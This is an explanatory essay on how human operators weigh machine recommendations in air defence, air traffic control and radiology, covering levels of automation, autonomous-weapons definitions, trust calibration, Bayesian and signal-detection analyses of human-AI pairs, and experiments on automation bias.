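# Human judgement and machine recommendations in defence and safety-critical decisions: how the interface between them works

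## Machine recommendations and the people who decide on them

A decision support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces use such systems to find targets and plan operations, air traffic controllers use them to spot aircraft on converging paths, and radiologists use them to look for tumours on scans. The person uses the software through an interface, usually a screen, whose design determines what they see, how long they have to respond and what happens if they do nothing. Engineers and psychologists have studied this arrangement since the 1970s, mostly in cockpits and control rooms, and much of the theory predates current AI.

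In a typical air defence decision, a radar picks up an echo every few seconds, and tracking software links the echoes into a track, which represents one object with a position, height, speed and heading. A second program tries to identify the object. It sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, checks the track against civil air routes, and compares its speed and climb with those of known aircraft and missiles. In this case, the object does not answer, follows no airway and is descending fast towards the battery, so the program labels it hostile. The symbol on the display turns red and a line of text recommends engagement. The operator at the display receives the recommendation, checks the other information on the screen about the track, and reports to an officer with authority to fire. That officer is the decision-maker, and she may never see the screen. She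 may hear only a single spoken sentence, such as "Hostile, inbound, ninety seconds."

By then several other people have influenced the decision. Engineers at a contractor chose which features count towards a "hostile" classification and set the threshold. A test organisation ran the system against recorded and live tracks and reported where it failed. Staff officers loaded the identification criteria for this deployment. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* uses the term "distributed agency" for the way a targeting decision is spread across many places and networked systems, and treats it as a basic operational, ethical and legal difficulty that better engineering will not simply remove. The officer is acting on choices that strangers made months ago, with ninety seconds to find out about any of them.

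### Stages and levels of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work that leads up to an action into four stages. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the radar track the range looks roughly like this:

| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The operator steers the radar and sees every echo | The software steers the radar and filters out echoes it classes as clutter |
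| Analysing it | The display gives speed, height and heading, and the operator works out what the object is | The software combines everything into one label: hostile |
| Choosing an action | The crew works out the options | The software recommends one response, or picks it |
| Acting | The crew aims and fires | The system aims and launches |

For the choice of action they used a ten-step scale that goes back to work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. In slightly simplified form:

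1. The computer offers no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out that one if the person approves.
6. It carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then always reports to the person.
8. It acts, and reports only on request.
9. It acts, and reports only when its own programming calls for a report.
10. It chooses and acts with no human part.

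Decision support occupies steps 2 to 4, and step 5 where the same machine executes the order after a person has approved it. The scale describes only one of the four stages, which is easy to forget when someone says reassuringly that "a human makes the decision". The air-defence system above is only at step 4 for the choice of action, but it is close to full automation in the two stages before that, because software has already filtered the echoes and reduced what remained to a single word. The officer therefore makes the whole decision with very little of the information needed to make it.

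Parasuraman and colleagues made the related point that automation changes human work as well as removing some of it. An operator who used to identify a track herself now has to check whether the software identified it correctly. That takes a different skill, and she may have less of the raw data to work from.

It is less clear how far the framework can guide design. In a reply to the human-factors researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning drew on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control and reported that models of this kind had been of little use in predicting how well people and automation would perform. The analysis they cited was still in preparation, so this is only a report from experienced experimenters. It is still a good reason to use the stages and levels to describe what a system does, and to rely on experiments to find out whether the design works.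 Classifying a system as "step 4" does not show that a crew will catch the errors.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The scale also helps to show where autonomous weapons, which have had most of the public attention, begin. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that lawyers and ethicists have written much more about these weapons than about the software that advises people on targets.

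The main American rule is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last reissued in January 2023. It covers the design, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It classes a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, the system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The boundary therefore falls between steps 5 and 6 on the ten-step scale. If the battery waits for the officer to approve each target, it is giving decision support, but if it fires unless she objects, it counts as an autonomous weapon, even though the two displays might look nearly identical.

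Other governments may draw the line elsewhere, because states have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons in international forums (Congressional Research Service, 2026). People also routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, although software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets can also meet the directive's test. They want the definition to cover any agent, embodied in a munition or running as software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That seems right, since the directive's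 wording depends on the human's role and doesn't mention hardware. But they also write that the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is a much wider test. A program that only ranks targets for an officer would count as a weapon system under that test, but as decision support under the narrower definition. The definition could change soon, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

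The Pentagon has also begun to consider crossing this boundary in its targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg News report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The revised doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating actions, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That is a move from step 5 or below to step 6 or above. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official's statement and the doctrine can both be true, because the passage about AI initiating actions comes from a chapter on the future of targeting.

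### Where such systems are in use

The best-known example in the US forces is the Maven Smart System, targeting and intelligence software that the military used in the 2026 war with Iran. According to CSIS, the deputy secretary of defense made it a program of record in March 2026, so it is no longer an experiment and has a settled place in the budget. In June 2026 the Pentagon also announced a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. Ukraine's counterpart to Maven, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas. It now combines drone video, satellite images, data from acoustic sensors and civilian reports sent through a chatbot.

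Intelligence analysis overlaps with this, but *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) sensibly treats processing intelligence and nominating targets as separate uses with different difficulties. A program that sorts a week of drone footage works at the first two stages, while one that proposes a building to strike works at the third, where its errors take the form of recommendations.

Civil uses are more familiar. Air traffic controllers have tools that project flight paths and flag pairs of aircraft that will pass too close. In hospitals, software marks suspect areas on mammograms and moves scans with signs of a stroke to the top of the radiologist's list. These fields are useful for studying the military case because they produce better evidence. A biopsy can settle whether the software was right about a shadow on a scan, whereas investigators may never establish who was in a building hit by an air strike.

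### Trust, reliance and assurance evidence

Whether the officer acts on the hostile label and fires depends partly on what she thinks of the system. In *Trust in automation*, a review that much of the later research builds on, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following the machine's advice. In the psychological model they use to connect the two, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action, though circumstances can stop a person from acting on an intention.

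An officer may trust the machine's label for a track but hold fire because her orders require a visual identification, or she may distrust the label but fire because there are forty tracks on the screen and she has no time to check this one. A questionnaire about trust would miss this difference between what she believes and what she does. Attitude scores can even predict the opposite of how people behave. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who grouped people using a scale meant to measure complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the group rated more complacent detected 53.4% of its failures, while the other group detected 18.7%.

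Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do. When trust exceeds capability, people tend to rely on the machine where they should not, as the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did when the navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. When trust falls short, people throw away useful help, as operators in some paper mills did when they rejected automatic controllers. (Engineers also use "calibration" for a property of the machine alone: if it attaches 90% confidence to a hundred labels, about ninety should be correct. A machine can have that property while its users trust it far too much.)

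Lee and See add that trust should be specific to particular functions and to the current situation, as well as right overall. Suppose the identification program is right 98% of the time over open sea and 70% of the time near a busy airport. An officer who has learned to trust it "about 85%" will doubt it too much over open sea and too little near the airport, even though her trust roughly matches its average accuracy.

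She can only do better if she knows about the difference, and that takes evidence from outside the engagement. Assurance evidence consists of the test results, known limits, reviews and monitoring data that justify confidence in a system for a stated use. Suppose the test organisation ran the program on 1,000 recorded tracks and it labelled 970 correctly, but only twelve of those tracks were airliners climbing out of a coastal airport, and it got five of the twelve wrong. The overall accuracy of 97% supports using the program over open sea. Twelve airliners are a small sample, but five errors among them are a strong reason not to rely on the program beside an airport until someone has run more tests. A message on the display that reads "hostile, 87%" is an output of the system, not assurance evidence. The evidence would be a record of how often tracks with that score turned out to be hostile.

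The words "for a stated use" matter most in that definition. Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle, in a 2024 concept note for the UK government, warn that institutions with rigorous rules and standards build most AI systems, while the people who use them in war will meet conditions that nobody planned for. A good test record in one theatre may be very weak evidence of how a system will perform in the next.

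### Whether software can be a teammate

Military writing often calls this "human-machine teaming". *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the British defence institute RUSI and an American partner, defines it as a process in which feedback between human and machine changes the behaviour of both. For example, an operator sends a drone into contested airspace under set rules, the drone classifies targets on its own, and its classifications change what the operator does next. The guide contrasts this with artillery, whose effects a gunner can predict and which produces no information the gunner must take into account. It uses "teaming" only for tasks in physical space and calls help with thinking and deciding "human-machine collaboration", which would cover our officer and her display. Few others make this distinction. The British concept note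 applies "teaming" to commanders sifting large data sets, and calls the growth of teaming in decision-making "inevitable, necessary, and desirable".

The objection to calling software a teammate is that it is a tool, and lacks a human colleague's shared goal, understanding of the situation and ability to answer for a mistake. The same British note accepts that current AI does not understand anything the way people do. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022) reports a similar objection to the word "trust", which on some accounts makes no sense for a thing without intentions or moral agency. It cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that trusting AI is unnecessary because engineers can build it so that humans remain accountable for its failures. Balis and O'Neill keep the word but define it without reference to motive, as having positive expectations of a system's behaviour.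 They also write of "artificial teammates" whom commanders must be able to challenge. Their paper builds on earlier work by QinetiQ, a company that sells technology to defence ministries.

The feedback loop between operator and machine does not settle whether the machine is a teammate or a tool. Operators also re-aim an ordinary radar set in response to the information it produces, yet nobody thinks of the radar as a colleague. But decision support differs from a simple tool such as a gun because it influences which facts reach its user. The identification program determines most of what the officer will know about the track, so it needs more checking than most tools, which is almost the opposite of what "teammate" suggests.

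Calling a system a "teammate" could matter because people may not take the word as a figure of speech. Lee and See review studies in which people respond socially to computers. Dominant users even prefer software that phrases its advice as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users prefer "Perhaps you should do this". A crew that hears "teammate" throughout its training could reasonably expect the system to warn them when it can't handle a situation, as a person would, but it will do so only if somebody designed and tested a warning for that case.

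## What a recommendation adds to a person's own judgement

Suppose that 2% of the tracks an air defence battery picks up are hostile, and that its identification program flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 5% of the harmless ones. A flagged track then has about a 28% chance of being hostile, though an operator could easily mistake the 95% detection rate for that chance.

Of 10,000 tracks, 200 are hostile, and the program flags 190 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 harmless tracks. The operator therefore sees 680 flags, of which only 190, or 28%, mark hostile aircraft. A flag is still informative, since it raises the probability that a track is hostile from 2% to 28%, but harmless tracks are so common that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

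Now the operator examines the flagged tracks herself. Suppose she recognises 80% of hostile tracks, mistakes 10% of harmless ones for hostile, and makes mistakes independently of the program. She will confirm the flag on 152 of the 190 hostile tracks and 49 of the 490 harmless ones. If she and the program both call a track hostile, the probability that it is hostile is 152 out of 201, or about 76%. If she disagrees with the flag, the probability falls to about 8%, because 38 of the 479 tracks she dismisses are hostile.

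Likelihood ratios make this sum quicker. A likelihood ratio is the rate at which a piece of evidence turns up when the track is hostile, divided by the rate at which it turns up when the track is harmless. The flag has a ratio of 95/5, or 19, and the operator's "hostile" has a ratio of 80/10, or 8. Bayes's rule, written in odds, then needs only multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × 19 × 8

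The odds before the evidence are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, so the odds after it are 152 to 49, which is 76% again. The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. In a raid where half the tracks are hostile, the flag alone gives odds of 19 to 1, or 95%, though the red symbol looks the same.

### Agreement that adds nothing

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bayesian rule of this kind for combining a person's answer with a model's. The rule assumes that the two answers are independent once the truth is fixed. For the operator, this means that a harmless track the program wrongly flagged must be no more likely to mislead her than any other harmless track. This condition is hard to meet when she works from the same display. If the program flagged an airliner because it was descending fast and had left its airway, and she checks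 its descent and position, she will probably make the same mistake.

In the extreme case, the operator calls every track hostile that the program flags. Her agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability that the track is hostile stays at 28% however carefully she looked. In a milder case, she confirms 90% of the correctly flagged tracks and 50% of the wrongly flagged ones, which gives a ratio of 1.8 and a probability of 41%. The officer cannot tell these cases apart from the report, which is always that the system and the operator both have the track as hostile.

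*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out the general case. A perfectly rational user discounts whatever the advice repeats from what she already knows, so having the advice can never make her decisions worse on average, although it helps her less the more it overlaps with her own knowledge. Losses occur when users fail to discount the overlap. One such failure is correlation neglect, or counting the same evidence twice. In the example here, an officer who does this arrives at 76% when the correct figure is 28%.

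### How sure is sure enough to fire

Whether 76% justifies firing depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, C_false the cost of shooting down a harmless aircraft, and C_miss the cost of letting a hostile one through. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Firing is the cheaper choice when

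p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) applies the same rule to a scientist deciding whether to run an experiment. With the payoff of a success set at one, the scientist should run the experiment if the probability of success exceeds the cost.

If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as missing a hostile aircraft, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. The table applies this to the 10,000 tracks, with one missed hostile aircraft as the unit of harm. The third rule adds a second independent check as good as the operator's, such as visual identification by a pilot.

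| Rule | Hostile aircraft shot at | Harmless aircraft shot at | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at every flagged track | 190 | 490 | 9,810 |
| Fire if the operator agrees with the flag | 152 | 49 | 1,028 |
| Fire if the operator and a second independent check both agree | 122 | 5 | about 176 |
| Never fire | 0 | 0 | 200 |

With the harms weighted this way, the battery would do better if it never fired than if it fired whenever the program and the operator agreed. Firing becomes worthwhile only with the second check, which raises the probability to 96%.

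For a ship under missile attack, a miss may instead be worse than a wrong shot. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold for firing is about 5%, and the crew should fire at a flagged track even when the operator thinks it harmless, because the chance that it is hostile is still 8%. On these figures, the operator's check can change the decision only if the threshold is between 8% and 76%, which means that a wrong shot is roughly between a twelfth as bad as a miss and three times as bad.

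Any fixed rule for when to fire implies such a ratio, including the identification criteria that staff officers load before a deployment. It's better to know which ratio a rule implies, even though nobody can measure the correct one and many people would refuse to assign a value to an airliner full of passengers.

### The operator and the alarm as one detector

Signal detection theory puts error rates and thresholds into one framework. Radar operators in the Second World War were among the first people researchers applied it to, according to Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory*. Each radar track produces some amount of evidence that it is hostile. Hostile tracks produce more on average than other tracks, but the amounts overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The decision threshold is the amount of evidence at which the observer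 reports "hostile". Lowering the threshold catches more hostile tracks and causes more false alarms, while sensitivity stays the same.

Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) write in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that signal detection theory is attractive because it measures accuracy separately from bias and applies equally to a person, a machine or the two together. If the evidence follows normal distributions, the program in the example has a d′, the theory's measure of accuracy, of about 3.3, and the operator has one of about 2.1.

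With these numbers, a rule that the program and the operator must both classify a track as hostile catches 76% of hostile tracks, with false alarms on 0.5% of harmless ones. The program alone, with a d′ of 3.3, would achieve the same rates if an engineer set a stricter threshold. The operator's confirmation adds nothing beyond that, because reducing both judgements to yes or no discards how strong the evidence was. If the two judgements were independent, and the operator's strength of evidence were added to the program's score with the best weights, the pair's sensitivity would be the square root of 3.3² + 2.1², or about 3.9. The pair would then catch 91% of hostile tracks with the same number of false alarms.

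Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed an operator who checks the process when an automatic alarm alerts her. They treated the two as a single detection system, in which person and alarm watch noisy channels that are partly correlated. They showed that the threshold designers usually choose, which gives the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm by itself, is not the best one for the pair. The pair's performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with how the operator monitors, and they concluded that designers could gain a lot by considering her workload when they set the threshold.

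In the radar example, loosening the program's threshold until it flags 10% of harmless tracks would catch five or six more of the 200 hostile tracks and add 490 false flags. An operator with spare time might make good use of the extra flags, but one already struggling with 680 flags would probably check all of them less well.

Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested the effect of overlapping information. People used an alarm to help them watch a system for abnormal states while doing an easy or difficult tracking task. The person and the alarm had identical, partly shared or independent information. The more information they shared, the lower the sensitivity of the combined system, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. This supports giving the operator a source that the program does not use, such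 as a telephone line to civil air traffic control, before improving their view of the program's own data.

### When a pair can beat its better member

Suppose the program is right on 90% of difficult tracks and the operator on 80%, with independent errors. Both are right on 72% of tracks and both are wrong on 2%. They disagree on the remaining 26%, where the program is right more often (18% of all tracks, against 8% for the operator).

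The pair's accuracy depends on how the officer settles those disagreements. If she always knew which answer was right, the pair would be right 98% of the time. If she tossed a coin, it would be right 85% of the time, which is worse than the program alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) shows that choosing at random always gives the average of the two accuracies, so it can't beat the better member. To improve on the program's 90%, the officer must choose correctly in more than 18 of every 26 disagreements, or about 69%.

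Correlated errors shrink the possible gain. If e_H and e_M are the error rates of the human and the machine, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = e_H × e_M + ρ × √(e_H(1 − e_H) × e_M(1 − e_M))

If the officer's errors and the program's have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 8% of tracks instead of 2%. The highest accuracy they can reach together falls from 98% to 92%, and the officer has to choose correctly in 86% of disagreements just to match the program. At a correlation of two thirds, the officer is wrong every time the program is wrong, so consulting her cannot improve accuracy.

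Guo and colleagues also claim that above a certain correlation, no rule based on the two answers and their confidence scores can beat the better member. They put this limit at a correlation of 0.8 for two members who are each right 80% of the time. The claim looks doubtful, because at a correlation of 0.9 such a pair still disagrees on about 3% of cases, and a reliable sign of which member is right in those cases would raise the pair's accuracy to 81.6%. The possible gain shrinks as correlation rises, but it reaches zero only when the correlation is perfect.

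The harder requirement to meet is a reliable sign of whether the person or the model is the better judge of a given case. Nalisnick and colleagues find that a system that assigns each case to one or the other needs this information. If an operator has just heard over the radio that an airliner's transponder has failed, she is the better judge of that track, but the assigning software has no access to what she heard. Her private information makes her useful, but it also makes it hard for the software to identify which cases to assign to her. Nalisnick and colleagues also cite a proof that, even when the person and the model both supply calibrated confidence scores, no fixed, non-trivial rule for combining them can guarantee a result at least as good as that of the worse of the two.

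Software can learn some of this from experience. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, trained algorithms to estimate the best decision in each case and show whose opinion agreed with it. On data from three earlier studies, following this advice would have raised the reward by 10 to 38%. They did not test it on live users, and the method needs data on how past decisions turned out. A hospital can often supply this data, but an air defence unit that rarely fires has very little of it.

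Byun and Wilder consider a decision-maker who does not know how good the AI is. If she knew exactly how its forecasts related to the truth and to her own forecasts, she could use any information it had that she lacked to improve on her own judgement. Without that knowledge, she can still be sure of an improvement if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors do not tend to go in the same direction as hers. When the errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be better, or she has to be worse, in proportion to the correlation. This is a strong argument for assurance evidence, because she can learn from a test record some of what she would otherwise have to guess.

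On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the errors in human forecasts and in those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a correlation of 0.96. A cautious combination of the two was no better than the human forecasts after statistical correction. On 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation was 0.22, and combining the forecasts reduced the error by about 3%. Telling the model to be contrarian or to look for what people had missed made the correlation negative in only one of twelve attempts.

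Seeing the advice can also make a person's errors more like the machine's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses the term "opportunity" for cases in which the AI is wrong and the human is right. In the example above, these are 8% of tracks. Suppose that after seeing the program's answer, the operator is right on 85% of the tracks the program gets right and 35% of those it gets wrong. Her overall accuracy is still 80%, so a test of accuracy alone would show no harm. But the opportunity has fallen from 8% of tracks to 3.5%, which makes her less than half as useful as a check on the program.

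### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest test of whether such gains occur in practice. After screening 5,126 papers, the three researchers combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These experiments gave 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

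People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. But the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This result differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as an officer does with a track, the loss was 0.27. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, there was a gain of 0.19, but it came from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

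Whether the human or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When the human was better, the pair outperformed the human alone by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the pair fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the machine. They illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with AI 90%.

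Assuming that people's errors were independent of the AI's, the hotel reviewers chose correctly in roughly 60% of their disagreements with the AI, whereas always following it would have been right in 69%. On the same assumption, the bird watchers chose correctly in about 86% of disagreements, whereas always following their own view would have been right in 61%.

Results varied enormously around this average, and many of the participants were crowdworkers doing unfamiliar tasks. In most cases, the average also gives all errors within a task equal weight. In the radar example, a program that never flagged anything would be right on 98% of tracks, compared with 95% for the real program. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may be worth including if she prevents rare and very serious errors, even if average accuracy falls. Where the law or military policy requires a human decision, the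 machine cannot be used alone, so the gain over the unaided person is the more relevant figure.

Two later papers qualify the result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappears if one looks only at the experiments from 2022 and 2023. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that people had usually had little chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten of the papers had any participants who were told whether their answers were right. Those with such feedback did slightly better than the best member alone, by 0.12, while those without it did worse, by 0.17. Both estimates are uncertain, and no experiment had varied feedback alone. Still, the finding makes sense, since people can hardly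 learn when to overrule a machine if nobody tells them when it was wrong. Training on recorded tracks, where somebody has established what each object was, could provide this feedback.

### Stronger models

The original experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the much smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers. So the disappearance of the loss in 2022 and 2023 does not seem to have started a trend. Combinations did better where the person and the AI did different parts of the task, but other differences between the experiments could explain that.

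AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update also excludes experiments with simple classifiers and rule-based aids, so its results are more relevant to a chatbot that summarises intelligence than to a program that labels radar tracks.

A better machine should help a perfectly rational user, but real users may not benefit. Nalisnick and colleagues mention a study in which improving the AI made the team perform worse. The sums above suggest one reason why this gets harder to avoid as the machine improves. If the program is right on 99% of tracks and the operator on 80%, with independent errors, the program is right in about 96% of their disagreements. Her decisions about when to overrule it must be right more often than that to improve on leaving it alone. Overruling it on a hunch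 will usually make things worse.

When targets are rare, though, a second opinion is useful even if the program is very good. Suppose the improved program flags 99% of hostile tracks and only 1% of harmless ones. If 2% of tracks are hostile, a third of its flags are still on harmless aircraft. When the operator independently agrees with a flag, the probability that the track is hostile rises from 67% to 94%. If a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a missed one, the battery should fire only when that probability is above 91%, so her answer still decides whether it should fire.

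## How people rely too much or too little on machine advice

The operator in the last example examined each flagged track and reached her own view of it, but real operators often don't. An operator may accept a wrong "hostile" label and report it to the officer, which researchers call an error of commission. She may also miss a hostile aircraft because the program did not flag it, which is an error of omission. Automation bias covers both errors, and means relying on machine advice instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. Complacency means checking less after the program has worked well for a long time. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, where an operator rejects correct labels, often after seeing the program make a mistake.

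Psychologists have proposed several causes of over-reliance on machine advice. Accepting a label takes less effort than checking it. An operator who is also answering the radio has to divide her attention, and she will give most of it to the red symbols. Even if she checks the label, it can act as an anchor, pulling her own estimate towards it, so that an airliner's ordinary descent begins to look like an attack. Responsibility can also spread so widely that nobody feels much of it. The operator assumes that the testers would have caught any fault, when the testers were counting on an operator to be watching. Researchers cannot tell these causes apart if an experiment records only the final answer.

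### Following wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. They saw each scan with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

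| Radiologists' experience | Scans graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of the gap comes from the help the radiologists got from correct suggestions, rather than the harm done by bad ones. They saw a suggestion with every scan, so nobody knows how well they would have done unaided. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

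A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), does have an unaided baseline. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan clear in 63.3% of readings without the AI and 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each group supplied only 30 readings per condition, so the lack of change among the very experienced readers could be due to chance.

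The problem may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

People can also judge a case correctly and still act on the machine's error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a simulation with trainee doctors. In 19.4% of the instances where they gave the correct BI-RADS grade, they still changed their plan for the patient to follow a wrong AI estimate. An officer might likewise doubt the system's "hostile" label but fire because the system recommends it.

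Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to useless advice from a robot. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before firing a missile or withdrawing. The robot's script described it as fallible, but participants did not know that the researchers had programmed it to disagree on half of the twelve trials, regardless of the right answer.

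In the first experiment, 135 students reversed the identification they had already committed to in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% before the robot's advice to 53.8% after it disagreed. In the second experiment, 423 online participants reversed theirs in 67.3% of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. A humanlike appearance and manner made little difference. Participants changed their minds 67.9% of the time with the humanoid robot and 65.1% of the time with a plain machine with a text box.

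The robot's agreement was as uninformative as its disagreement, but it made people about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. So when an operator reports that she is certain, she may be certain partly because the machine agreed with her.

Participants who had first seen civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first seen enemies. In the simulation, at least, wrong advice was therefore more likely to prevent a strike than to cause one. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they want the study repeated with trained people.

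### When following the machine is sensible

People who often follow wrong advice may still be acting sensibly. In the earlier example of difficult tracks, the program is right in 69% of its disagreements with the operator, so an operator with no other information should follow it every time. She would then follow all of its wrong advice, and an experimenter who counted only those cases would diagnose severe automation bias. Experimenters learn more by comparing how often people follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice, because the difference shows whether people can tell the two apart.

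In their working paper *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026), researchers at the Wharton School, coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own. In an interview with Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave distinguishes this from using a calculator, where the person hands over a sum but stays in charge of the reasoning.

The Evidence-Based Investor describes three experiments in which 1,372 participants answered puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult a ChatGPT assistant, and hidden instructions made it right on some puzzles and wrong on others. According to AI Productivity's *UPenn Study*, 359 participants followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they could tell good advice from bad only slightly.

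The effect on participants' scores was smaller than these rates suggest. *The AI Mind Trick*, from Brian's Newsletter, reports that, compared with people who had no assistant, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Participants did not always consult it, and many who copied a wrong answer would presumably have got that puzzle wrong anyway. On these figures, even an assistant that was wrong half the time would have raised the average score by about five points, which supports the view that using it was reasonable.

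In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Shaw told Marketplace that time pressure traditionally makes people answer more intuitively. In a *Stanford Daily* opinion piece, *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) writes that the limit roughly tripled the odds that people would follow the faulty assistant instead of overriding it. This figure is second-hand, and it refers to the odds, not the rate. If people followed wrong advice 60% of the time without a limit, the odds would be 1.5 to 1, and tripling them would raise the rate to 82%. Thirty seconds is also generous by military standards, since an operator with 90 seconds and 40 tracks has about two seconds for each.

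Another 2026 experiment used a model that was usually wrong on the questions, to try to rule out the possibility that people were delegating sensibly. Accuracy was 27% without AI and 9% with it, rising only to 16% when people using AI were paid for correct answers, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. But whether reliance is sensible depends on what a person has reason to believe about the machine, and people who have found chatbots right about most things have some reason to trust a new one.

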